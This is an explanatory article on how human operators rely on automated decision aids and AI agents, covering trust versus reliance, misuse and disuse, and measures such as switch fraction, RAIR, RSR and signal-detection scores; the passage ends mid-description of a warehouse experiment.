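# Human operators' reliance on an autonomous agent's suggestions: measurement, models, perceived capability and agreement

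## What does it mean to rely on an automated system's suggestions?

A person relies on an automated system when they let its suggestion or action determine what happens. Psychologists and engineers have studied this behaviour since at least the 1980s, at first in cockpits, on ships and in factories, and more recently among people who take advice from software on diagnoses, routes or code. The operator is the person with the final say. A decision aid is a system that suggests a choice without making it. Much of the research is about whether operators follow such systems at the right times.

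Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, use search and rescue as their example. A coordinator looking for someone lost in the hills has divided the land into sectors and must decide where to send each searcher next, whether that searcher is a person on foot or a drone. The coordinator first picks a sector, such as a wooded slope. The decision aid shows its own suggestion only after that choice, and may base it on a calculation of where the lost person has probably walked or how long they can survive in that terrain. It may suggest the same slope or a stream bed two kilometres away. The coordinator keeps the first choice or switches, the searcher sets out, and the process repeats for the next task. The aid cannot dispatch searchers itself, so it can influence the search only through its suggestions.

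Keeping or switching is behaviour that anyone in the control room could record, while the coordinator's expectations of the aid are an attitude that nobody can observe directly. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions many later papers adopt, calls the attitude "trust" and the behaviour "reliance". It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review links trust to reliance through a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. For example, the coordinator may believe that the aid did well in the last two searches, come to trust it, and intend to follow its next suggestion, but then leave that suggestion unread because three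 radio calls arrive at once.

Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See list workload and the operator's self-confidence among the other influences, and they point out that operators sometimes leave a trusted system switched off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as an exhausted coordinator with no better idea might. This difference between trust and reliance matters when researchers infer one from the other. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, observe that researchers often use reliance as a proxy for trust, and warn that a careless measure of this kind may capture only reliance.

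An aid's true capability is how well it does the task, which is distinct from both the operator's trust in it and their reliance on it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches true capability, overtrust when it exceeds it, and distrust when it falls short. The operator has no direct access to true capability and works from an estimate, the perceived capability, which can be too high or too low.

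### Misuse, disuse and the meaning of silence

The standard terms for the two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can leave failures unnoticed or distort decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

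Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse to false alarms, which they attribute to designers setting a system's sensitivity without considering how rare its target is. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs of a valley and a lost person appears in five of them. Software that wrongly flags only 1% of the empty pictures will still raise about a hundred false alarms and at most five true ones. A coordinator who has opened forty flagged pictures and found only boulders has some reason to stop opening them.

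An alarm system also conveys information when it stays silent, so operators can respond to it in two ways. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls these compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as the alarm directs when it sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. The coordinator complies by opening a flagged photograph and relies by leaving the unflagged ones unopened. On Meyer's analysis, a rational operator would base compliance on how often alarms turn out to be true and reliance on how often silence turns out to be safe. False alarms should then reduce compliance and missed targets should reduce reliance, so one person could reasonably show a lot of one and little of the other.

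Outside the study of warnings, most writers use "reliance" for following a system in general, and the distinction seems not to matter for an aid that always suggests a sector. It matters again if the designer lets the aid withhold some suggestions, because the coordinator may then read silence as approval of the first choice, whether or not the designer intended that.

Researchers often attribute misuse to two psychological causes, automation complacency and automation bias. Complacent operators monitor the system less closely and so miss a failure, as when a coordinator stops checking the drone's track while handling the radio. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks competing for their attention and the manual ones draw it away from the automated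 one. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for evidence. For example, a coordinator might send a team to the suggested stream bed without reading the witness statement on the desk. A single wrong decision to follow the aid is not enough to establish either explanation of over-reliance.

### Handing over control and accepting advice

The literature uses "rely" for both the crew of the Royal Majesty and the search coordinator, although they were doing different things. The crew had handed a continuous process to automatic control and were supposed to monitor it. The coordinator receives one piece of advice at a time and makes a decision before receiving the next.

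Much of the older research concerns handing control over to automation. Lee and See describe reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, though they concede that this simplifies what is often a matter of degree. In one laboratory set-up they report, a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants could run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Research on advice has its own standard arrangement, which Raees and Papangelis call the judge-advisor system. The human is the judge, who hears the advice and then decides.

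The most important difference between relying on automatic control and relying on advice is what happens when the operator does nothing. Under automatic control, an operator who does nothing keeps relying on the system, which runs until somebody intervenes, whereas a search coordinator who receives advice must choose before any searcher moves. Each piece of advice is also right or wrong by itself, and the operator can often compare it with an initial choice. A supervisor watching an automatically controlled pump may have no plan to compare, only a sense of whether the pressure looks normal.

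The common definition of over-reliance covers both taking advice and delegating. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that definition as either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consultation, in which someone asks a system for ideas and keeps full control of the result, from delegation, in which someone accepts the system's answer without revising it. By that standard, a programmer who accepts a single suggested line of code has delegated, though a judge-advisor researcher would say that the programmer took advice.

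Findings about when operators switch off an automated controller may not apply to when they accept a suggestion. Operators may be slow to switch off a failing controller because they were not looking, but that is unlikely to explain why a coordinator accepts a suggestion that is on the screen and awaiting an answer. Models of one situation are also applied to the other. Heintzman and Williams describe a coordinator who judges one suggestion at a time, yet their model puts the coordinator in one of two states at any moment, relying on the aid or choosing manually, as if the aid were being switched on and off.

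Current software agents mix the two situations within a single task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe a typical case in which an agent stops partway through a programming job to ask the developer for permission to run a command or change the code. The request resembles advice because the agent needs the developer's consent to act, but the agent works with little or no supervision before and after it. The developer also may not have considered which command should come next, so there is often no initial choice to compare with the agent's proposal.

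A setting can determine how much a user judges individual proposals and how much they supervise a process. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) presents a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows. At its "assist" level, the agent answers questions and proposes changes that the user applies, which is advice in the ordinary sense. At the default "approve" level, the agent edits files in the user's project folders and runs commands without asking, but it needs approval to change anything outside those folders or submit a workflow. The designers require approval for outside changes because an edit to certain files could alter the agent's own permissions. At this level, the user therefore supervises the agent's work inside the project folders and judges individual proposals to change anything outside them or submit a workflow.

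People can stop judging an agent's proposals even when it asks them to approve each one. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful, but they suggest that an approval prompt is a poor guarantee that anyone has weighed the proposal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A developer who approves a request without reading it has handed over control to the agent. Some users do this openly by turning on automatic approval. Wu and colleagues cite usage records of Claude Code,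 Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users did so more often but also interrupted the agent more often, having moved from judging each request to supervising the agent.

### Why more reliance is not the goal

Counting every followed suggestion as a success would make sense only if a decision aid never erred. Yet earlier researchers often tried to maximise how far people follow advice, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions.

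In a task with two options, suppose the operator alone is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%. Following every suggestion raises the operator's score from 70 right answers in a hundred to 80, but the operator also adopts all twenty of the aid's mistakes, including any on which their own first choice was correct. Raees and Papangelis decline to call this appropriate reliance, despite the higher score, because the operator is merely complying. On these figures, following every suggestion is still the best policy for an operator who has no means of spotting the aid's errors. But it leaves the human with nothing to contribute, and in search and rescue the human usually has something. For example, the coordinator may have heard from a ranger that a footbridge is out, which the aid's map does not show. According to Heintzman and Williams, a coordinator who gives the aid too little weight ignores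 critical information, and one who gives it too much suppresses the rescuers' first-hand experience.

Relying appropriately on an automated system means being able to tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones, and following only the right ones. A coordinator who tossed a coin would also accept some right suggestions and reject some wrong ones, but only by chance. Lee and See use "appropriate reliance" in their subtitle but, as *Explain To Decide* points out, never define it. Their main concern was whether trust matches the system's capability, which is a weaker condition. A coordinator who knows that the aid is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust, but still can't tell whether a particular suggestion is wrong. It helps if trust also has what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that it varies with the particular function and moment. For instance, the coordinator might have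 learned that the aid does well on open moorland and badly in forest.

Researchers measure appropriate reliance in several competing ways, but any measure has to account for both kinds of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people who work with AI, requires tests to score both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise, a coordinator who rejected every suggestion could get full marks for catching all of the aid's mistakes, despite also rejecting its correct suggestions.

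## How is reliance measured?

Researchers measure reliance by counting operators' actions. Their measures differ in which decisions they include and whether they account for who was right, so two operators with the same score on one measure can have very different scores on another.

### Time, agreement and switching

With an automatic controller, a researcher can record how long the operator leaves it on:

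share of time in automatic mode = time under automatic control ÷ total time

An operator who lets the controller run a pump for 45 minutes of a one-hour trial has a reliance score of 75%. This score is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the operator may have chosen automatic control for those 45 minutes or forgotten about the pump. The log also doesn't show whether manual control would have worked better.

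A decision aid makes separate suggestions, so researchers can count decisions instead of minutes. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two common fractions:

agreement fraction = final choices that match the suggestion ÷ all choices

switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the suggestion ÷ all initial disagreements

The agreement fraction is the share of final choices that match the aid's suggestion, whereas the agreement rate is the share of initial choices that match it. Suppose a search coordinator makes 20 sector assignments. The coordinator's initial choice matches the aid's suggestion in 12 of them, and the coordinator switches to the suggested sector in two of the other eight. The agreement rate is then 60% (12 of 20), the switch fraction 25% (2 of 8) and the agreement fraction 70% (14 of 20).

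When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the operator moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

If the coordinator first thinks the lost person has walked 4 km, the aid suggests 8 km and the coordinator settles on 5 km, the estimate has moved 1 km out of the 4 km between it and the suggestion. The weight of advice is therefore 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis inverts the fraction, which would give 4 in this example.) In a choice between two options, the operator can only stay or switch, so every weight is 0 or 1 and their average is the switch fraction.

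If the coordinator's first estimate and the aid's suggestion are both 8 km, the formula divides by zero. Any measure of this kind has the same difficulty, because reliance can't be observed when the suggestion matches the initial choice. A coordinator who has already chosen to send a team to the wooded slope, and then gets the same suggestion, would send the team there whether or not they read it. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines an operator's reliance level as the probability that the operator goes with the aid in cases where the two differ. The switch fraction estimates this probability.

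The agreement fraction includes the matching cases anyway, and they can make up most of it. In a two-option task, if the operator is right with probability p, the aid with probability q, and their errors are independent, they will agree by coincidence with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When a task has two options and the operator and the aid make errors independently, an operator who is right 70% of the time and never sees the aid's suggestions will still agree with an aid that is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases. For an operator who is right 90% of the time and an aid that is right 95% of the time, the agreement fraction is 86%. A high agreement fraction may therefore show only that both are good at the task.

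People's own reports also suggest that much agreement is coincidental. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) asked 112 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, first alone and then with a model's prediction. After each answer, participants rated how much they had relied on the model. In 29% of trials where they agreed with the model, the rating was below 3 on a seven-point scale. Agreement may still affect operators in ways their final choice doesn't show, such as by making them surer or less inclined to check, and it can change how they treat later suggestions.

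### Recording an initial choice

The switch fraction requires an initial choice, which not every experiment records. In a sequential design, participants answer alone, see the suggestion and answer again. In a concurrent design, they see the problem and the suggestion together and answer once. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, and some used both.

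A concurrent experiment can measure how often people end up with the aid's wrong answers, but not how many of those mistakes they would have made without it. A control group that works without the aid partly solves this problem. If people working alone choose the wrong option in 30% of the cases that the aid gets wrong, and people with the aid do so in 65%, the aid accounts for the 35-point difference. This is an average over the group, so it doesn't identify which people the aid misled or in which cases.

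Asking people for an initial choice can itself change their behaviour. He and colleagues describe earlier work in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked for an answer before showing the advice, as one of three ways to reduce over-reliance. Switch fractions from sequential experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow an aid that shows its answer at once. This matters less for the search coordinator, whose aid is built to wait for a first choice. Developers approving an agent's commands often make no initial choice, and one cannot be recovered afterwards from a log of approvals and overrides.

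In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 participants sort 216 images into two categories without help, then sort the same images at least a day later with advice from a simulated AI. Collecting the initial answers in a separate session avoids making people commit themselves just before they see the advice, but people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The published counts imply that the first answer already matched the advice in 16,876 trials. In 1,945 of these, about 12%, the participant switched to the opposite answer in the second session. The advice can hardly have caused these switches, since it supported the first answer. Some of the switches towards the advice in other trials were presumably also ordinary changes of mind.

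### Two operators with the same switch fraction

Even when initial choices are recorded well, the agreement and switch fractions don't measure whether the operator switched in the right cases. The table covers 100 two-option cases with the 70%-accurate operator and the 80%-accurate aid, whose errors are independent. It gives the expected number of cases of each kind and how two operators, A and B, respond.

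| Before the operator sees the suggestion | Cases | A switches in | B switches in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and aid both right | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the operator right | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the aid right | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With only two options, "neither right" means both picked the same wrong answer. Operator and aid therefore agree at first in 62 cases and disagree in 38. A and B each switch in 19 of the 38, so both have a switch fraction of 50% and an agreement fraction of 81%. But A finishes with 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 right answers and B with 56 + 18 + 13 = 87. A would have got 80 right by following every suggestion. B does better than either the operator or the aid alone.

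Scoring only the disagreements shows the difference. A is right in 19 of the 38 disagreements (50%) and B in 31 (82%). He and colleagues call this measure "accuracy-wid", for accuracy with initial disagreement. It doesn't show which mistakes an operator makes, however, so someone who rejected a dozen good suggestions could have the same score as someone who accepted a dozen bad ones.

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that separate the two mistakes. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the counting rules for each case. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) uses only cases where the operator was wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) uses only cases where the operator was right at first and the aid was wrong.

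RAIR = cases in which the operator corrects the first choice to match the aid ÷ cases in which only the aid was right

RSR = cases in which the operator keeps the right first choice ÷ cases in which only the operator was right

For A, RAIR is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.50 and RSR is 7 ÷ 14 = 0.50, the values expected if each choice were made by coin toss. For B, RAIR is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75 and RSR is 13 ÷ 14 = 0.93. An operator who always follows the aid has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

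Averaging RAIR and RSR into one score would lose their main advantage, which is that they can show effects in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations using similar examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A single score could have shown no change, although the estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall.

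Real groups can differ in much the same way as A and B. He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers and an aid that was right on four questions out of six. They then compared people who had underestimated their own score with people who had judged it correctly. On the first six questions, the two groups had nearly the same agreement fraction (70% and 69%) and switch fraction (50% and 53%). But those who had underestimated their score got 72% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for the other group. The largest gap was in RSR (0.67 against 0.41).

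Those RSR figures come from few observations per person. The aid was wrong on only two of the six questions, so a participant had at most two chances to keep a correct answer, and someone whose initial answers to both were wrong had none. When a question has four options, the operator and the aid can disagree and both be wrong. Such cases count towards the switch fraction and accuracy-wid but not towards RAIR or RSR.

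### Telling good advice from bad

An operator may follow more right suggestions because they have learned to recognise them, or because they have started to accept suggestions of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two possibilities. Let a right suggestion be the signal. The hit rate H is the share of right suggestions that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong ones, counting only cases of initial disagreement. Then

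d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the operator tells right suggestions from wrong ones. The second, c, measures a general leaning, and a negative value means a leaning to accept.

In a two-option task, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR, so the analysis needs no new data. A accepts half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones, so d′ and c are both zero. B has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.4, which indicates good discrimination and a slight tendency to keep the first choice.

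If A instead switches in three quarters of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, RAIR rises to 0.75, RSR falls to 0.25, and the expected score rises from 75 to 77.5. But d′ is still zero, because A has become no better at spotting bad suggestions. The score rises only because the aid is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements.

A rise in "appropriate reliance" can therefore come from acceptance alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell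 right advice from wrong.

Peters and Scharlau use the same mathematics to measure how well participants do the task itself, such as telling photographs from AI-generated images. They compare each person's d′ with and without advice. Average d′ was 0.95 without advice, 2.46 when the advice was right, and 0.28 when it was wrong. Appropriate reliance would have produced a gain from right advice and little or no loss from wrong advice. These participants had a large gain but also a substantial loss, so to a considerable extent they were just following the advice.

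Peters and Scharlau also instructed about half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Wrong advice lowered this group's d′ by 0.64, against 0.68 in the other group, a difference too small to be sure of. Right advice raised it by 1.4, against 1.5 in the other group, which was a clearer difference. So the warning may have slightly reduced over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The overall switch fraction was 61% in both groups, though one of the paper's tables gives 39% because its "yes" and "no" columns are reversed.

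### How much reliance would be best?

Neither d′ nor the two ratios show how much a particular operator should rely on a particular aid. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to address this question, starting from a contradiction in earlier studies. People working with an aid often score below the aid alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes in such experiments find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong suggestions, which suggests that people follow the aid too much.

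Operator A has this problem. Of A's 25 mistakes, 13 came from accepting wrong suggestions (the seven bad switches and the six shared errors) and 12 from rejecting right ones. Comparing only the scores, 75 for A and 80 for the aid, would suggest that A should rely on the aid more.

Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by comparing the operator with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the right conclusions from it, and then picks either the operator's first answer or the aid's. Their method uses four scores:

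- R₀, the baseline, is the better of the operator alone and the aid alone.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- Rᵐ is the best score open to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the aid exactly as often as the real operator does.
- B is the real operator's score.

The difference R − R₀, which they write as Δ, is the most that combining operator and aid can add. Two kinds of loss follow:

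reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, because the operator misjudges whether they or the aid is more likely to be right.

Suppose that the 38 disagreements in the 100 cases fall into two kinds that a careful operator could recognise. The aid is right in 18 of the 19 disagreements of the first kind, and the operator is right in 13 of the 19 of the second kind. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid in the first kind and the operator in the second, and gets 56 + 18 + 13 = 87 cases right. The baseline is 80, so Δ is 7. The appropriate reliance level is 19 out of 38, or 50%.

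A and B both follow the aid in 50% of disagreements, so neither has any reliance loss. B scores 87 and has no discrimination loss either. A scores 75, which gives a discrimination loss of (87 − 75) ÷ 7, or about 1.7. A's total loss is above 1, so A performs worse than the baseline. An operator who follows every suggestion scores 80, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. A already relies on the aid the right amount but needs help recognizing which suggestions to follow, so telling A to trust the aid more or less would not address the problem.

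The example also shows why hindsight is a harsh standard. Because the clues are imperfect, even the ideal decision-maker accepts one wrong suggestion and rejects six right ones, and the usual definition of appropriate reliance counts all seven as failures. A perfect RAIR and RSR would require 94 right answers, which nobody could reach with this information. Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition treats all mistakes alike. Siding with the wrong party matters less when both were about equally likely to be right than when one was clearly more likely to be right, and their measure reflects this because it counts lost score.

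The method requires a lot of data. The researcher must know how often the operator and the aid are each right in each kind of case, which is feasible when hundreds of people judge the same 20 profiles but much harder for a rescue team that runs a few searches a year. Some of the discrimination loss may also be impossible for any human to avoid, because the ideal decision-maker makes full use of the available information.

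### Self-confidence

Operators who are sure of their first answer switch less, whatever they think of the aid. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, participants rated their reliance 7.8% lower when they were confident than when they were unsure. The model's confidence mattered less, with ratings 2.4% higher when the model was confident.

This can distort comparisons between studies, or between two parts of the same study. For example, an operator might switch in 20% of disagreements when sure and in 70% when unsure. On a hard set of cases, the operator is right 70% of the time and feels sure in 50% of disagreements. On an easier set, the operator is right 90% of the time and feels sure in 80% of disagreements. If the aid is right 80% of the time on both sets and its errors are independent of the operator's, the switch fraction falls from 45% on the hard set to 30% on the easy one, while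 the agreement fraction rises from 79% to 82%. Reliance therefore appears to fall by one measure and rise by the other, although the operator's opinion of the aid is the same on both sets.

Averages that ignore self-confidence can also hide where an aid helps. Papantonis and Belle found that the aid improved overall accuracy in the group that saw the model's predictions and confidence. When they split the results by the model's confidence, neither half showed a significant improvement. When they also split them by the participants' confidence, the gain reappeared in cases where the person was unsure and the model was sure. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole disappears or reverses in the parts. The loss of significance could also come from splitting a small sample, but their advice to record the operator's confidence along with the initial choice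 holds either way.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern across people. Participants who overestimated their own score had a switch fraction of 32%, against 53% for those who judged it correctly. He and colleagues conclude that an inflated view of one's own ability leads to under-reliance. But under-reliance may also partly explain the overestimates. The aid was right on two thirds of the questions, so rejecting its advice tended to lower a person's score, which made the same self-estimate more likely to be too high. Asking people to rate their confidence before they see the advice, as in the salary experiment, avoids this problem.

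### Why questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust or rely on a system is much simpler than measuring their behaviour, and their ratings are somewhat related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on an AI also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Peters and Scharlau report a correlation of 0.43 between trust ratings and switching. Correlations of this size explain only about 18% of the variation between people.

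Ratings and behaviour can also change differently over time. Peters and Scharlau's simulated AI gave advice that was right about 90% of the time at first, steadily worsened until it was right less than half of the time, and then recovered. Trust ratings fell while the advice was poor and had not recovered by the end, but performance returned to the same d′ of 2.0 as before the advice worsened. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that participants were now neglecting good advice.

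In the salary task, participants rated their trust in the model 5% higher when they were confident in their own answer than when they were unsure, but they rated their reliance on it lower. This may be because confident people often see the model agree with them, and so find it trustworthy without needing it. When participants switched to the model's answer, they rated their reliance 33% higher than in other trials, but their trust only 5.5% higher.

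In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, participants who trusted the AI more gained more from its correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more to its wrong advice (−0.39). Trust went with a readiness to accept advice whether or not it was correct, so high trust is not a sign of appropriate reliance.

Questionnaires can measure reliance when there is no behaviour to count. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts among 134 industrial decision-makers. A dashboard makes no suggestions that a manager could accept or reject, so the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each system for later decisions. They call this intended reliance and distinguish it from actual reliance.

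### Many measures and little agreement

There is still no standard set of measures for reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measured reliance by the final choice alone, counting every accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance and every rejected right suggestion as under-reliance. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which considers only cases where either the person's initial choice or the agent's suggestion was right, but not both. The remaining two classified cases by whether the initial choice, the suggestion and the final choice were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, although accuracy alone does not measure reliance. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, eight reported under-reliance, ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. The agreement and switch fractions were each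 used in eight studies.

Studies that use the same word may measure different things. The review's text describes over-reliance as agreeing with incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix divides the number of correct initial choices that the operator abandoned by the number of all initial disagreements. A third measure, 1 − RSR, has the same numerator but divides by only the disagreements in which the operator was right. For operators A and B, these measures give very different results.

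| What "over-reliance" counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of all wrong suggestions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Right initial choices abandoned, out of disagreements in which the operator was right | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Right initial choices abandoned, out of all disagreements | 7 of 38 (18%) | 1 of 38 (3%) |

Six of B's seven errors in the first row are cases in which B and the aid independently made the same mistake, so the aid did not cause them. A reader who took B's 35% from one study and A's 18% from another would miss this and think B more gullible than A.

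Standards for over-reliance also differ. Figliè and colleagues list three: people over-rely if they accept suggestions more often than the system is right, if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or if they abandon right answers for wrong suggestions more often than they correct wrong answers with right ones. A and B both end up with the aid's answer in 81% of cases, and the aid is right in 80%. Both therefore over-rely by the first standard, even though B made the best choices the available information allowed, but neither over-relies by the other two.

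The terminology is not settled either. When an operator replaces a wrong answer with the aid's correct one, He et al. call it "positive AI reliance". Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call it "beneficial over-reliance" and note that others call it "correct adherence". Most of the literature defines over-reliance as a fault, so "beneficial over-reliance" is easy to misread.

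The studies in the review also share features that limit what the measures can show. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers, and most treated each decision as a separate event, so they reveal little about how reliance develops over a long series of suggestions. Nearly all used tasks with a known right answer, which RAIR, RSR, d′ and the two losses of Guo and colleagues all require. A search coordinator may learn the right answer only days later, when someone finds the lost person, and may never learn whether a rejected sector would have been the better choice. During the search, the aid can record only whether the coordinator agreed with it, switched to its suggestion or kept their own first choice.

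## How does the operator's view of the system's capability affect reliance?

When an operator and a decision aid disagree, the operator has to judge which of them is more likely to be right. A well-informed operator would know two numbers for the case at hand: p, their own chance of being right, and q, the aid's. If their errors are independent and the task has two options, the aid is right and the operator wrong with probability q(1 − p), while the reverse happens with probability p(1 − q). This gives

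P(aid right, given a disagreement) = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If an operator is 70% sure and disagrees with an aid that is right 80% of the time, the chance that the aid is right is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. If the operator is 90% sure, the chance falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 31%. It exceeds 50% exactly when the aid's accuracy, q, is higher than the operator's own chance of being right, p, so the operator should follow the aid in that case and otherwise keep their first choice.

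An operator who applies this rule case by case can do better than the aid alone. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time and the operator 70%. The operator is 55% confident in half of the cases and 85% confident in the other half, and this confidence matches their accuracy. If they follow the aid in the first half and their own judgement in the second, they will be right 82.5% of the time.

The comparison between p and q holds even if the errors are not independent, though the size of the percentages would change. But both numbers must describe the same kind of case. An aid that is right 80% of the time overall may do worse in the cases that leave a search coordinator unsure, such as a search in fog, when neither people nor drones can see much. The rule also treats both mistakes as equally serious, whereas a coordinator would reasonably want better odds than 51% before sending a team across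 a flooded river.

Real operators don't know p and q, so they work from self-confidence and perceived capability. A wrong estimate of either does harm only when it changes which is higher. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. An operator who thinks it is right 95% of the time will correctly follow it when 70% sure of their own choice, but will wrongly follow it when 90% sure. An operator who thinks it is right 65% of the time will wrongly reject it when 70% sure. If operators follow anything like this rule, their reliance should depend on the difference between the two estimates, and a researcher who measures only their opinion of the aid will predict reliance poorly.

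### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) is a doctoral thesis supervised by Neville Moray. Its four experiments used the simulated pasteurisation plant mentioned earlier, which had three automatic controllers. Participants rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

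In the first experiment, Lee introduced temporary and continuous faults and found that they affected trust over several trials. This is inertia, the tendency of trust and reliance to change slowly after the system's performance changes. After a temporary fault, the controller works as well as before, so an operator whose trust recovers slowly will do unnecessary manual work. During a continuous fault, an operator whose trust falls slowly will leave a faulty controller on for too long. Peters and Scharlau provide a later example, in which participants' trust did not recover when the AI's advice did.

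In the second experiment, Lee used a time-series model to describe how participants' use of the three controllers changed from one trial to the next. Trust and self-confidence, together with a fixed bias for each person, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Some of this good fit must come from the biases, because they already include each person's usual tendency. A third experiment gave the same result under different faults and showed that the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, and some patterns of checking were associated with poor performance.

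Trust alone predicted use much less well. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists three slightly negative correlations between trust and use (−0.23 to −0.17) from a pasteurisation-plant experiment with 18 participants. Correlations this small can't be distinguished from zero in such a small sample, and they provide no evidence that the more trusting operators used the automation more.

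Patton also tested the idea on a larger scale, with 155 students in a simulated warehouse. They had to send off each truck within three seconds of its filling up while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An automatic alert signaled when to dispatch, and it was right for 13 out of 15 trucks. After working with and without the alert, each student chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice twice, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

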